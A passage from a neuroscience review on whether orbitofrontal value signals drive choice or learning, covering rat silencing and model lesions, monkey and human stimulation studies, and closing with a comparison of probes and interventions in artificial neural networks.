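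Researchers often find chosen value signals in the OFC. If these signals are used for choosing, they should track the value of the port that the rat chose. If they are expectations used for learning, they should track the value of the port that is about to give or withhold water. The second pattern was much more common in these rats.

### Silencing at two moments

The researchers then used halorhodopsin to silence the OFC of nine other rats on a small share of trials. Outcome-period silencing lasted from about when the rat reached the outcome port until it finished drinking. The paper gives two slightly different starting points for this period, both after the choice. Choice-period silencing lasted from the end of drinking until the rat entered a choice port on the next trial.

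Silencing during the outcome period lowered the planning index on the next trial (p = 0.0007), as did silencing during both periods (p = 0.007). Silencing during the choice period alone had no detectable effect (p = 0.64), and each of the other two conditions had a significantly larger effect. Four control rats without halorhodopsin showed no significant effects.

The outcome period is a useful control for the choice period because the rats, the light and the area were the same, so weak silencing is unlikely to explain the negative result. Other regions may still have compensated, so the OFC could contribute to the choice as one of several sources. The paper's title says that value in the OFC drives "learning, not choice", which is a stronger claim about choice than the evidence supports.

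### Simulated lesions

The timing of the silencing alone cannot show which process it impaired, because a rat that has just received water may already be deciding what to do next, and silencing the OFC then could disrupt that choice. Miller and colleagues therefore damaged different parts of their model and compared the results with the rats' behaviour.

To do this, they gave the old value and the reward separate weights in the learning rule, which becomes

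V(o) ← aV(o) + br + (1 − a − b)·½,

where a is the weight on the old value and b the weight on the reward. The ½ is the reward that a rat would expect if it chose at random. In the undamaged model, a + b = 1 and the rule is the same as before. Each simulated lesion reduced one parameter to 30% of its normal size on the affected trials. The parameter was a, b, or the weight that the values of the choice ports have in the choice.

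The lesions differ in how they change the influence of past outcomes. For a rat that visits the same outcome port three times in a row, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the rule gives these weights:

| Simulated lesion on the latest trial | Latest outcome | One trial earlier | Two trials earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Value counts less in the choice | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Reward counts less in learning | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
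| Old value counts less in learning | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the rats, outcome-period silencing significantly reduced the influence of the previous two outcomes (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02) but not that of the latest one (p = 0.2). This matches the bottom row, because the old value summarizes earlier outcomes, and a rat that loses it while learning will neglect those outcomes and respond to the latest one. Since the rats still learned from the latest outcome, Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies the expected value and that learning happens elsewhere.

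The OFC encoded the reward more strongly, and in more units, than the expected value of the outcome. Yet the rats behaved as if silencing had removed the expected value and left the effect of the reward intact. Ranking the signals by how well they could be decoded would therefore have misidentified the one whose loss explained the change in behavior.

The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. With nine rats, a p-value of 0.2 does not rule out a moderate loss of influence for the latest outcome. The lesion of choice fits the data worse because it predicts a loss in all three columns. But a mixture of impairments could also produce a large loss for earlier outcomes and a small one for the latest.

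The rats may also have lost a belief instead of a value. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* argues that animals may infer which hidden state the world is in, instead of gradually learning values. A rat doing this would believe, with some confidence, that the left outcome port is currently the good one, and would update that belief after each outcome. Losing the old belief would have the same effect as losing the old value. Miller and colleagues note that in their model this belief corresponds closely to the difference in value between the choice ports. If the OFC's main function were to hold this belief, one might expect far more than 7% of units to carry that difference.

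### Limits of the rat experiment

The only reward was a fixed-size drop of water, so the outcome signal might reflect expected water rather than value in general. Separating the two would require several kinds of reward, as in the juice experiments.

It is also unclear which part of the monkey brain corresponds to the rat's OFC. The rat area shares anatomical features with areas 11 and 13 of the monkey's OFC, but also with parts of the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys with damage to the OFC and the adjacent ventromedial area could still choose normally and learn which option had earned a reward, while damage to the ventrolateral area impaired this learning. The rat's OFC may therefore combine functions that are divided between two areas in monkeys.

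The results also conflict with experiments on juice choices, in which silencing the OFC of mice or electrically stimulating it in monkeys disrupted the current choice. The OFC might drive choice only between different kinds of goods, which the two-step task does not include, although Gardner and colleagues' rats chose between flavours and silencing had no effect once they had enough practice. Differences between species may also explain the conflict. Miller and colleagues mention another experiment in which rats chose between options that varied in probability and amount. The rats' OFC carried no offer values, and silencing it changed how previous trials influenced choice but not how the offers did.

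To reconcile these results, Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC may help an animal revise its strategy whenever the animal has new information to combine with what it knows. In the two-step task, this would happen between trials, and we would call it learning. In a juice task, it might happen while the animal looks at the offers, and we would call it deliberation. This fits Gardner and colleagues' findings that rats needed the lateral OFC to choose after a meal had changed what a food was worth, and to choose between new pairs of foods. But if the revision comes before the choice and changes it, value in the OFC does affect the current choice. Under this proposal, learning and choosing are therefore no longer sharply distinct, at least outside the two-step task.

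### Stored and inferred values

Other researchers divide value signals by where the value comes from. An animal can store a value from past experience with a cue (a cached value) or infer one from what it knows about how events are connected. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, tested whether rats need the OFC for both kinds.

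The test used sensory preconditioning. Rats first experience cue A followed by cue B, with no reward. Next, B comes with food. When the experimenters then present A alone, the rats normally look for food. A has never come with food, so the rats must be using the connections from A to B and from B to food. B has a stored value because it came with food directly.

When Jones and colleagues silenced the OFC during the final test, the rats no longer responded more to A, but their response to B did not change. If the OFC signalled value whatever its origin, both responses should have weakened. They also found that rats needed the OFC for learning only when the expectation that guided the learning was inferred.

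The result of the final test is hard to explain if the OFC supports only learning, because the test involved no reward to learn from. It also does not fully agree with results from the two-step task. In the model of that task, the values of the choice ports are inferred and those of the outcome ports are stored, so the distinction between inferred and stored values predicts that silencing should matter most during the choice. Miller and colleagues found the opposite. Practice might explain the difference, since rats in the two-step task make the same inference on every trial, while rats in the preconditioning test make theirs for the first time.

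The OFC may also contribute information other than value to inference. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, Sadacca and colleagues (2018) recorded OFC neurons during the same procedure and found that they signal the associations between the sensory cues. Costa, Scholz and colleagues (2021) silenced rats' OFC only while the rats were learning which cues predicted which foods, and later paired one of the foods with illness. When the rats were then tested with a working OFC, they responded less to both cues, instead of only to the cue for the food that had made them ill. They had learned that the cues predicted food, but apparently not which food.

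### Theories of what the OFC does

Researchers also disagree about what the OFC computes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) compares two main theories. According to value theory, the OFC represents how much each option is worth so that the animal can choose. According to task-state theory, it represents the structure of the situation, including features that the animal cannot see and has to infer. *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Map of Task Space* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) presents an early version of task-state theory.

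Reversal learning shows how the theories differ. An animal learns that object A brings food and object B does not, and then the experimenters swap the outcomes. If the animal has two internal states, "A is good" and "B is good", it only has to recognise which one applies; otherwise it has to unlearn the old values and learn new ones. Wilson and colleagues simulated OFC damage by leaving the animal only the states it can see. The simulated animal can still learn and make simple decisions, but its behaviour gets worse as the task depends more on hidden features.

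Monkeys with OFC damage can learn normally which new objects bring rewards, which is a problem for value theory. According to Barack, Padoa-Schioppa responded by distinguishing value for choice from value for learning, which in principle "have nothing to do with one another". If so, evidence from learning tasks has little bearing on a theory about choice.

Barack argues that a theory's hypothesis about what a region computes determines which experiments seem relevant, so researchers who hold different hypotheses will cite different parts of the same evidence. He therefore doesn't treat this as mere evasion. The two-step task makes it harder to cite only part of the evidence, because the same rats both choose and learn, and the experimenters measured values for both. A value theorist could still object that the rats were not choosing between goods, but could not claim that they were only learning.

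There is also evidence against task-state theory. Barack cites monkeys with extensive OFC damage that could still follow a hidden strategy, which required choosing from one group of pictures four times in a row before switching to another. Other regions, including the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex, also represent task states. Knudsen and Wallis propose a compromise in which the OFC sets up or updates the values attached to states. Barack objects that animals with OFC damage have learned initial values normally.

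*Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* supports a role for the OFC in updating. Silencing areas 11 and 13 in two monkeys did not affect their initial learning about new stimuli but impaired their performance after a reversal. The monkeys had to choose both before and after the reversal, so a general inability to compare values would have affected both phases. However, the silencing drug acted throughout the session, so the experiment cannot show whether the monkeys needed the OFC when they received the reward or when they next chose.

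### Timing the silencing and modelling its effects

Silencing a region for a whole session often leaves it unclear whether the region's value signals are used for choosing or for learning. In earlier work, Miller and colleagues had silenced the OFC with a drug throughout the two-step task, and the planning index fell, which fitted either role. Silencing the OFC at specific moments narrowed down when the rats needed it, and the simulated lesions helped identify its role.

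Timed silencing of another region points to a role in choosing rather than learning. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, silencing the secondary motor cortex during the choice period made mice choose less accurately, but silencing it during the outcome period had no significant effect on accuracy. This is the reverse of the pattern in the rats' OFC, and is what we would expect from a region that helps make or carry out the choice.

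The model also needs to give value more than one role. Past outcomes had less influence overall after silencing. If Miller and colleagues had used a model in which silencing could change only how strongly value influences choice, it would have fit this result as a weaker influence of value on choice, and they would have concluded that silencing affected the decision. They could distinguish an effect on learning from an effect on choice because their model allowed silencing to remove the old value's effect on learning without changing the effect of the latest reward.

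A fitted model can also separate processes that a single measure of performance would combine. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, researchers silenced the lateral OFC of eight mice and fitted a model of how the animals timed their responses. Normally, the mice accumulated evidence at a rate that depended on the context. With the OFC silenced, the probability of a lapse varied significantly with the context, but the rate of accumulation no longer did.

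But simulated lesions can only reveal impairments in processes that the model includes. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports an automated search for programs that predict rats' choices in the two-step task. Removing directly learned action values from these programs usually made little difference to the fit, which agrees with Miller and colleagues. However, all nine programs stored a separate value for each option, while the earlier model they were compared with used a single number for the rat's relative preference. With separate values, a rat can forget the value of the option it didn't choose at a different rate from the one it chose. Faster forgetting would also reduce the influence of earlier outcomes. Repeating the simulated lesions in these programs would therefore test whether the OFC supplies an expectation for learning or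 helps the rat remember past rewards.

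## What does electrical stimulation add?

Silencing the OFC can show that choices depend on the region, but a deficit could have many causes. Stimulation allows a stricter test. If the brain uses the firing of certain neurons as a measure of juice A's value, making them fire more should lead the animal to choose A more often. A general disturbance would flatten the choice curve, but there is no reason it would shift choices towards the juice the experimenters predicted.

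The classic example comes from the visual area MT, where cells that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in narrow columns. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, currents of about 10 μA (millionths of an ampere) biased monkeys' judgements of motion, because they affected only one column. Currents of 40 μA or more made the judgements more variable, apparently because they also reached columns that preferred the opposite direction.

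The OFC has no such columns. Cells that encode the value of juice A are mixed with cells that encode the value of juice B, so an electrode excites both. If the current makes both juices seem better by the same amount, the comparison between them does not change. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this problem by either showing the juices at different times or making an extra spike represent more value for one juice than for the other.

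### Stimulation during one offer at a time

In one experiment, two monkeys saw two offers of juice in turn, each for half a second, and then chose between them. On half of the trials the researchers stimulated the OFC for 300 to 600 milliseconds, during the first offer in some sessions and during the second in others. They added a term for the order of the offers to the usual choice curve:

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A) ± a₂).

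The sign is plus if A came first and minus if B came first, so a positive a₂ means the monkey favours whichever juice comes second.

Stimulation at 100 μA or more during one offer biased choices towards the other. This held for stimulation during the first offer (29 sessions) and the second (25 sessions). The relative value of the juices did not change systematically. Only stimulation during the second offer made choices more variable.

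The direction of the bias is surprising, because electrical stimulation makes neurons fire more, and more activity in offer value cells should mean a higher value. In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, one referee asked how stimulation could bias the monkey against the offer on the screen. Ballesta and colleagues proposed two explanations.

Neurons may respond less to extra input when they are already active. The cells for the juice on the screen are active, so the current might add only two spikes per second to them but four to the quiet cells for the other juice. The current would then raise the value of the other juice more.

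Strong currents may also replace a cell's normal output, an effect called hijacking. Suppose that the current hijacks a fraction ξ of the offer value cells while juice A is on the screen, and that the brain reads a value V_H from the hijacked cells, whichever juice they encode. The monkey then compares

(1 − ξ)V_A + ξV_H with V_B + ξV_H.

The hijacked value appears on both sides and cancels out. If both juices are worth 6 and ξ is 0.2, A effectively counts as 4.8 and B still counts as 6.

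The referee noticed that the first explanation conflicts with the team's other experiment, which assumes that firing increases linearly with value. Ballesta and colleagues replied that strong currents may push cells beyond their natural range, where the response levels off. But they acknowledged that this explanation was "at best partial", because the natural responses curve slightly in the opposite direction.

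Neither explanation may be needed, because the current might have distracted the monkey during one offer and so led it to give that offer less weight. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of the stimulation matters, but it is weaker evidence that the current changed a value signal.

### Making a spike worth more for one juice

The other experiment relied on the fact that offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Their firing rates span about the same interval whether that range is wide or narrow, so each extra spike represents more value when the range is wide.

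Let one unit of value be the value of one drop of B, and suppose that the monkey values one drop of A at two drops of B. In one session, the experimenters offer up to five drops of A and up to four drops of B, so the values run from 0 to 10 for A and from 0 to 4 for B. If the firing rate of each group of cells spans 10 spikes per second, one added spike per second is worth

10/10 = 1 unit of A, but only 4/10 = 0.4 units of B.

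A drop of A now seems to be worth 2 + 1 = 3 units. To match it, an offer of B must also reach 3 units, of which the current supplies 0.4, so the monkey should be indifferent between one drop of A and 2.6 drops of B. In general, the change in relative value is

δρ = (δr / Δr)(ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B,

where δr is the added firing rate, Δr the span of firing rates, ΔV_A and ΔV_B the two ranges of value, and u_B the value of one drop of B. The same current should have different effects in different sessions:

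| Range of A | Range of B | Value added to A | Value added to B | Relative value (2 without stimulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

So the current should favour whichever juice has the larger range. This is a good prediction to test because the experimenters can reverse it without moving the electrode or changing the juices.

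Ballesta and colleagues tested it in two monkeys over 97 sessions. They showed both offers together for one second and applied a current of 50 μA throughout that second. The shift in relative value correlated with the difference in range in each monkey. The combined correlation was about 0.34, so the difference in range explained only about 12% of the variation between sessions. The researchers expected a noisy result, since the current may work better at some sites than at others. The steepness of the choice curve did not change systematically.

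The researchers also reanalysed the experiment with successive offers. They again found the bias towards the larger range at 50 μA and, more weakly, at 25 μA, but not at 100 μA or more. They had not planned this analysis when they collected the data, so it supports the finding but is not a fully independent test.

Stimulated and unstimulated trials came in random order, and the bias was a difference between the two. Stimulation also ended before the monkey received any juice. The bias is therefore unlikely to reflect an effect on learning from the outcome, although such an effect seemed to better explain the results of silencing in the two-step task. In monkeys choosing between juices, activity in the OFC can affect the current choice.

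### Could the monkeys have been following a simpler rule?

A referee suggested that the current might have prevented the monkeys from evaluating either offer, so that they simply picked the juice they had chosen most often that day. The objection was serious because the monkeys did tend to choose the juice with the larger range more often. Across sessions, the correlation between the difference in range and the share of choices for A was at least 0.71.

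In response, Ballesta and colleagues selected 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often and this correlation was absent. The bias should have disappeared in these sessions if the monkeys had only been falling back on their most frequent choice, but it still correlated with the difference in range. The correlation was at least 0.45, slightly higher than in the full set of sessions.

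On 33 occasions, the researchers also ran two consecutive sessions with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias usually moved towards the juice whose range had become relatively larger (p = 0.007). A fixed preference for one juice, or a site that happened to contain more cells for that juice, can't explain this shift. The result doesn't by itself rule out the referee's explanation, because changing the amounts can also change which juice the monkey chooses more often. The two controls are therefore more convincing together.

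### What the inference assumes

The predicted bias arises only if the rest of the brain corrects for adaptation when it reads the OFC, as the stability of monkeys' preferences already suggested it does. If it instead treated every spike as worth the same amount regardless of the range, the added spikes for A and B would cancel out in the comparison.

The current must also excite about as many cells for A as for B, at least on average across sites. And it must add value overall, which is not guaranteed because some offer value cells fire less when value rises. Extra spikes in those cells should count as a loss of value. According to Ballesta and colleagues, cells that fire more with value outnumber the others by about three to one. If the current affects all of them equally, a quarter of the added spikes cancel another quarter, leaving half of the potential effect. If the two types were equally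 common, there would be no bias.

Monkeys normally respond faster when the juice they choose is worth more. Stimulation also made them respond faster, which the researchers cite as evidence that the current added value. Greater alertness could also have made them faster, so the bias in their choices is better evidence.

The researchers attribute the bias to offer value cells, not to the other two groups of cells in the OFC, chosen juice cells and chosen value cells. Chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range of values. Chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. Exciting either group should therefore not favour the juice with the larger range. This argument works well if the cells belong to separate groups. If many neurons mix these variables, the bias is still evidence for signals that adapt to each juice's own range, but not for a specialised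 class of cells.

The experiment also can't show that monkeys need the OFC to choose, because stimulating it would shift their choices even if it were only one of several sources of value information.

### How far does the current reach?

An electrode excites more than the cells next to it. In a common approximation, the current needed to excite a cell directly grows with the square of the cell's distance from the tip, so a current I reaches cells within a radius of

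r = √(I / K),

where K depends on the type of cell. Raising the current from 5 to 125 μA therefore makes the radius five times as large and the volume 125 times as large.

The current also excites fibres that pass through the area. One referee thought this could explain the effects of the strongest currents. Ballesta and colleagues could not rule this out, but replied that Kuwabara and colleagues had made mice choose less consistently by silencing the OFC with light, which does not affect passing fibres in the same way. The mouse result makes it more plausible that disturbing the OFC itself would make choices less consistent, but it doesn't show which cells or fibres the current affected in monkeys.

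Weaker currents reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to Ballesta and colleagues, earlier work suggests that currents below about 50 μA make cells fire only indirectly, through synapses from other neurons. Some of those neurons may be in other regions. If their fibres carried range-adapted values and also branched to a third region, exciting them could produce the bias towards the larger range without the OFC's own cells.

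Stimulation also produces patterns of activity that the brain would never produce on its own. When juice A becomes more valuable, some cells normally fire more, others fire less and many don't change. A current drives nearby cells of every kind together, in time with its pulses. As the example with two mixed neurons showed, adding equal activity to both can change one downstream signal and leave another unchanged. So if stimulation has no effect, that is poor evidence that the brain ignores a signal. An effect in a predicted direction is more informative, because an arbitrary pattern would be unlikely to produce it.

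### Disrupting the comparison without changing the values

In the experiment with successive offers, the strongest currents made choices more variable only when delivered during the second offer, when a comparison first becomes possible. Ballesta and colleagues took this as a sign that the current had disrupted the comparison.

A referee thought the results suggested that the offers are not compared in the OFC. If they were, the OFC would have to represent the value of the first offer while the second was on the screen, and a current applied then should affect both values and cause little bias. But the bias was at least as strong as when the current was applied during the first offer. The researchers replied that offer value cells do not keep firing to hold the first value in memory. In their recordings, the first value instead changed the activity of chosen juice cells just before the second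 offer appeared, so a current might well affect the two values differently. They still removed a sentence claiming that the result showed the OFC was directly involved in the comparison.

The 2022 experiment, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, tested this with much weaker currents of 5 to 15 μA. In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, the monkeys' choices became more variable, while the relative value of the juices and the effect of their order hardly changed. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, choices did not become more variable.

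Several other explanations seem unlikely. The monkeys did not make more errors or respond at a different speed, so they probably had not lost interest. Unlike mice whose OFC was silenced, they were no more likely to favour one side or repeat their previous choice. The stimulation probably did not disrupt planning of the eye movement either, because the monkey OFC has little information about where the targets are and such a weak current should not reach motor areas.

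Comparing the results at all the currents reveals an odd pattern:

| Current | Bias towards the larger range | Bias towards the other offer | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 μA | No | Little or none | During the second offer |
| 25 μA | Weak | No | No |
| 50 μA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 μA or more | No | Yes | During the second offer |

If 10 μA disrupts the comparison, it is strange that 25 and 50 μA do not. The researchers suggest that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, which upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition. Intermediate currents, they suggest, preserve the balance by exciting both inhibitory and excitatory cells. At the strongest currents, hijacking and passing fibres may account for the variability. The balance explanation fits computer models of the decision, but nobody measured the balance in these monkeys, and the researchers call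 it speculation.

The experiment also does not show which process the current disrupted. The monkey has to remember the value of the first offer while it looks at the second. Adding random noise to this memory would make choices more variable without favouring either juice, just as adding noise to the comparison would. The result therefore links the OFC to a step during the second offer, which may be the comparison or the recall it depends on. As the researchers point out, the result also does not rule out that other regions take part in the comparison.

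The researchers interpret the result as evidence against models in which the brain accepts or rejects each option in turn. If the brain worked that way, stimulation during either offer should have affected choices. But the task encouraged monkeys to wait for the second offer, so the argument is stronger against models that treat the two offers alike than against the general idea of deciding in steps.

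### Opposite effects in the ventral striatum

Stimulation of other value-coding regions is harder to interpret because the experimenters could not predict the direction of its effect. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys one of six pictures, worth between 0.12 and 0.42 ml of liquid. The monkey could accept that amount by releasing a button, or keep the button pressed and take whatever the next picture was worth. In the 125 ventral striatum neurons recorded, value signals tended to appear before signals about the monkey's choice.

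The researchers then stimulated 56 sites in two monkeys with 100 μA while the first picture was on the screen. The monkeys accepted more often with stimulation at some sites and less often at others. The average effect was close to zero (p = 0.37), but the effects varied more between sites than they would by chance (p = 0.006). Each site's effect was also in the same direction in the first and second halves of the trials.

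The effect was clear only for the picture worth 0.30 ml, which the monkeys sometimes accepted and sometimes refused. Nejime and colleagues suggest that the brain is easier to influence when the monkey is undecided. An S-shaped choice curve would produce the same pattern even if the current always added the same amount to the decision. For example, a shift of 0.3 on the scale inside Φ raises a 50% probability of accepting to 62%, but raises a 98% probability only to 99%.

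Two types of output neuron in the striatum may explain the opposite effects. In rodents, activating one type promotes approach and activating the other promotes avoidance. The two types are intermingled, so the current may have excited more of one type at some sites and more of the other elsewhere. This is plausible, but the researchers did not know which cells they had stimulated.

They also used light to stimulate only the fibres that bring dopamine to the ventral striatum, which largely avoids the problem of passing fibres. At 50 sites in two monkeys, the effects again went in both directions. The two types of output neuron cannot easily explain this, because dopamine should excite the type that promotes approach and suppress the type that promotes avoidance, and both effects should make the monkey accept more often. Nejime and colleagues list several other possible explanations, including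 differences in the local neurons' existing activity, but they did not record how the added dopamine changed that activity.

These experiments show that activity in the ventral striatum can affect the current choice, but not that it does so by changing value. Monkeys always released the button to accept and held it to refuse, so a greater readiness to act would increase acceptance just as a higher value would. In a control task where the monkeys had to release the button after a signal, stimulation did not change their speed on average. But they never had to decide whether to act, so this task could not detect a change in their tendency to do so. A version of the choice task in which monkeys released the button to refuse would separate the two explanations.

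### Stimulation in people

Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, which gives researchers a rare chance to stimulate the human OFC directly. Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded from the OFC of 15 such patients for the preprint *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*. The patients' willingness to take risks correlated strongly with how closely slow rhythms in the OFC were synchronized. Stimulating the OFC electrically made people take fewer risks and respond faster, without making their decisions worse overall.

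The effect shifts preference in one direction, so a general impairment is unlikely to explain it. But people may avoid a gamble because it seems less valuable, because they worry more about losing, or because they decide too quickly to consider the possible gain. The last explanation is worth testing because responses were faster. Unlike the experiment with two ranges of juice, this one does not link the direction of the bias to a known code for value.

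Electrode position also matters in people. Cecchi, Collomb-Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Direct stimulation of anterior insula and ventromedial prefrontal cortex disrupts economic choices*, found opposite effects in the upper and lower parts of each region. Stimulating the lower part of the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the side of the frontal lobe, made people more sensitive to possible losses and less willing to take risks. Pantis, Lyu and colleagues, in *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, describe earlier findings from the human OFC as mixed, with several not replicated. A single result from a small group of patients should therefore be interpreted cautiously, especially since doctors choose electrode sites for treatment rather than to test a theory of value.

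Researchers can also stimulate healthy people's brains through the scalp, although much less precisely. *The precision of value-based choices depends causally on fronto-parietal phase coupling* (Polanía, Moisa and colleagues, 2015) tested whether value-based choices depend on communication between the front of the brain and the parietal cortex. In some blocks, 27 people chose which of two pictured foods they would rather eat, and in others they judged which of the same two pictures was larger. Meanwhile, the researchers applied a current over each region that rose and fell 55 times a second, with one current peaking when the other was at its lowest.

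The stimulation made food choices less consistent with people's earlier ratings, but it did not significantly affect their judgements of size. The difference between the tasks was also significant (p = 0.02), and it remained when the researchers compared food choices and size judgements of similar difficulty. Poor vision or a general loss of attention would probably have affected both tasks.

Another 27 people received currents that peaked at the same time in both regions, and their choices did not change. In a third experiment, with 32 people and six different delays between the two currents, accuracy again fell when the currents were exactly opposed. The timing therefore mattered, not just the presence of a current. However, changing the timing also changes the current's path through the head, so the experiments cannot completely isolate communication between the two regions.

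The researchers fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. The best explanation was that the evidence about value had become more variable from trial to trial, with no change in its average strength. This describes the deficit more specifically than saying that people chose badly, but the current did not make anyone prefer a particular food, and nobody knows which neurons it affected. Polanía and colleagues therefore provide evidence that value-based choices depend on the timing of activity in these regions, but not that a particular value signal drives those choices.

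### Stimulating cells with a known role

The most direct solution to the problem of intermixed cells is to record from individual neurons, find out what each one encodes, and stimulate only the chosen ones. With light-sensitive proteins and a narrow enough beam, researchers can do this for single cells in some animals. In the example where the values of A and B run from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 4, an extra spike per second should have these effects:

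| Stimulated cells | Relative value (2 without stimulation) |
|---|---|
| Cells that fire more as the value of A rises | 3 |
| Cells that fire less as the value of A rises | 1 |
| Cells that fire more as the value of B rises | 1.6 |
| Equal numbers of cells that rise with A and with B | 2.6 |

Such an experiment would test the size of each effect as well as its direction. It could also test opposite predictions for cells that lie side by side. If both predictions held, spread to other regions would be a poor explanation. For comparison, the researchers could stimulate the same number of cells that do not encode value. If stimulating the A cells had no effect, but the same method clearly changed other behaviour, that would be much better evidence against their role than finding no effect with an electrode.

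A bias towards juice A would not by itself show that the cells carry value, because they might signal the identity of the juice or a tendency to choose it. The researchers would also need to vary the range of amounts. If the cells carry value, doubling the range for juice A should double the value of each added spike, so the relative value in the first row should rise to 4.

The review *Glial cells in anorexia* describes a related experiment that used this approach to study feeding. Researchers identified OFC cells that responded to food and others that responded to social contact. Stimulating the food-responsive cells increased feeding, and stimulating the social cells reduced it. An electrode could not have shown that two groups of cells within the OFC have opposite effects on feeding. But the experiment does not test whether the cells supply the value of an offer, because eating more is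 not the same as valuing a food more in a choice.

Other experiments have changed choices by stimulating a particular type of cell or connection, without selecting cells by what they encode. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), two monkeys chose between new pictures that led to the same reward, but for one picture, light also stimulated dopamine neurons when the reward arrived. After about ten trials, the monkeys preferred that picture. Light on the other side of the brain, where the neurons had no light-sensitive protein, had no effect. *A ventral tegmental area GABAergic projection to the ventral pallidum* (2026) reports that stimulating an inhibitory pathway while mice consumed a reward changed which reward they preferred.

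Both experiments changed the animals' preferences, but the stimulation came after the choice, so it probably affected what the animals learned about the rewards. To test whether a value signal affects the current choice, researchers would have to stimulate the cells while the offers are visible and stop before the reward arrives. They would also have to keep the added activity within the range that real offers produce, because a stronger burst might influence the choice even if the cells' normal activity does not.

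## What do artificial networks show about decoding and use?

Artificial neural networks raise the same question as brains, because researchers can decode information from a network without knowing whether the network uses it. But researchers can test whether it does far more thoroughly than they can in a brain. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit's activation is a number that the network calculates from earlier activations. Researchers can record every unit, and running the same input twice gives identical results. If they change a single activation on the second run, any difference in the output must come from that change.

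Artificial networks largely avoid two problems with brain experiments. A signal can't come from unrecorded cells, and a trained network doesn't slowly adapt to damage, because its connections stay fixed during testing. But other layers may still compensate for a missing signal within a single run.

Networks also differ from brains in architecture and training. Language models, for example, have no spikes and learn mainly by predicting text, so results from them are not evidence about how the OFC works. The results are still relevant to inferring use from decoding, because that inference has the same form for networks and brains. If a decoder can work on activations that have no effect on a network's output, successful decoding is not enough to prove use in a brain either.

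### Probes and control tasks

Researchers call a decoder for an artificial network a probe. The simplest kind calculates w·x + b, like the linear decoders for neurons, except that x is a list of the network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in networks' activations.

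A flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, with each word keeping the same tag in every sentence. A probe could predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

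| Probe | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The linear probe and the small network predicted real grammatical tags equally well, but the small network was almost as good at memorising random ones, so we can learn less about ELMo from its success. The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second.

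Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checked that its probes were not simply recognising where in a chain of reasoning each set of activations came from. This is similar to the worry that a value decoder may only recognise the displays.

A probe that passes a control task has found something in the activations, but the network may still not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction in the language of causal inference: a probe measures an association, and only an intervention can measure an effect. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a method called amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and tests whether the network's own performance suffers. If w has a length of 1, researchers can remove the probe's direction by replacing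 x with

x − (w·x)w.

The probe then produces the same output for every input. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers usually have to train a new probe and repeat the step several times.

Three other interventions are common. Ablation sets some activations to zero, much as silencing suppresses neurons. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, which is closer to stimulating neurons. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Patching has no close equivalent in brain experiments, because nobody can replace a monkey's OFC activity on one trial with its activity from another.

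### Swapping activations in a network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied probing and swapping to a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects, and compared the results. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. Another token gathers information from the whole image and provides the answer. The images contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, and the trained network counted them all correctly.

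Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They also ran the network on pairs of images, such as a square with a rectangle and the same square alone, and copied tokens between the runs.

| Token | Layers | Probe's accuracy | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Changes the answer when it adds or removes an object |
| Object | Middle | Still imprecise | Changes the answer, even if the object is in both images |
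| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| Whole image | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| Whole image | Final | High | Changes the answer |

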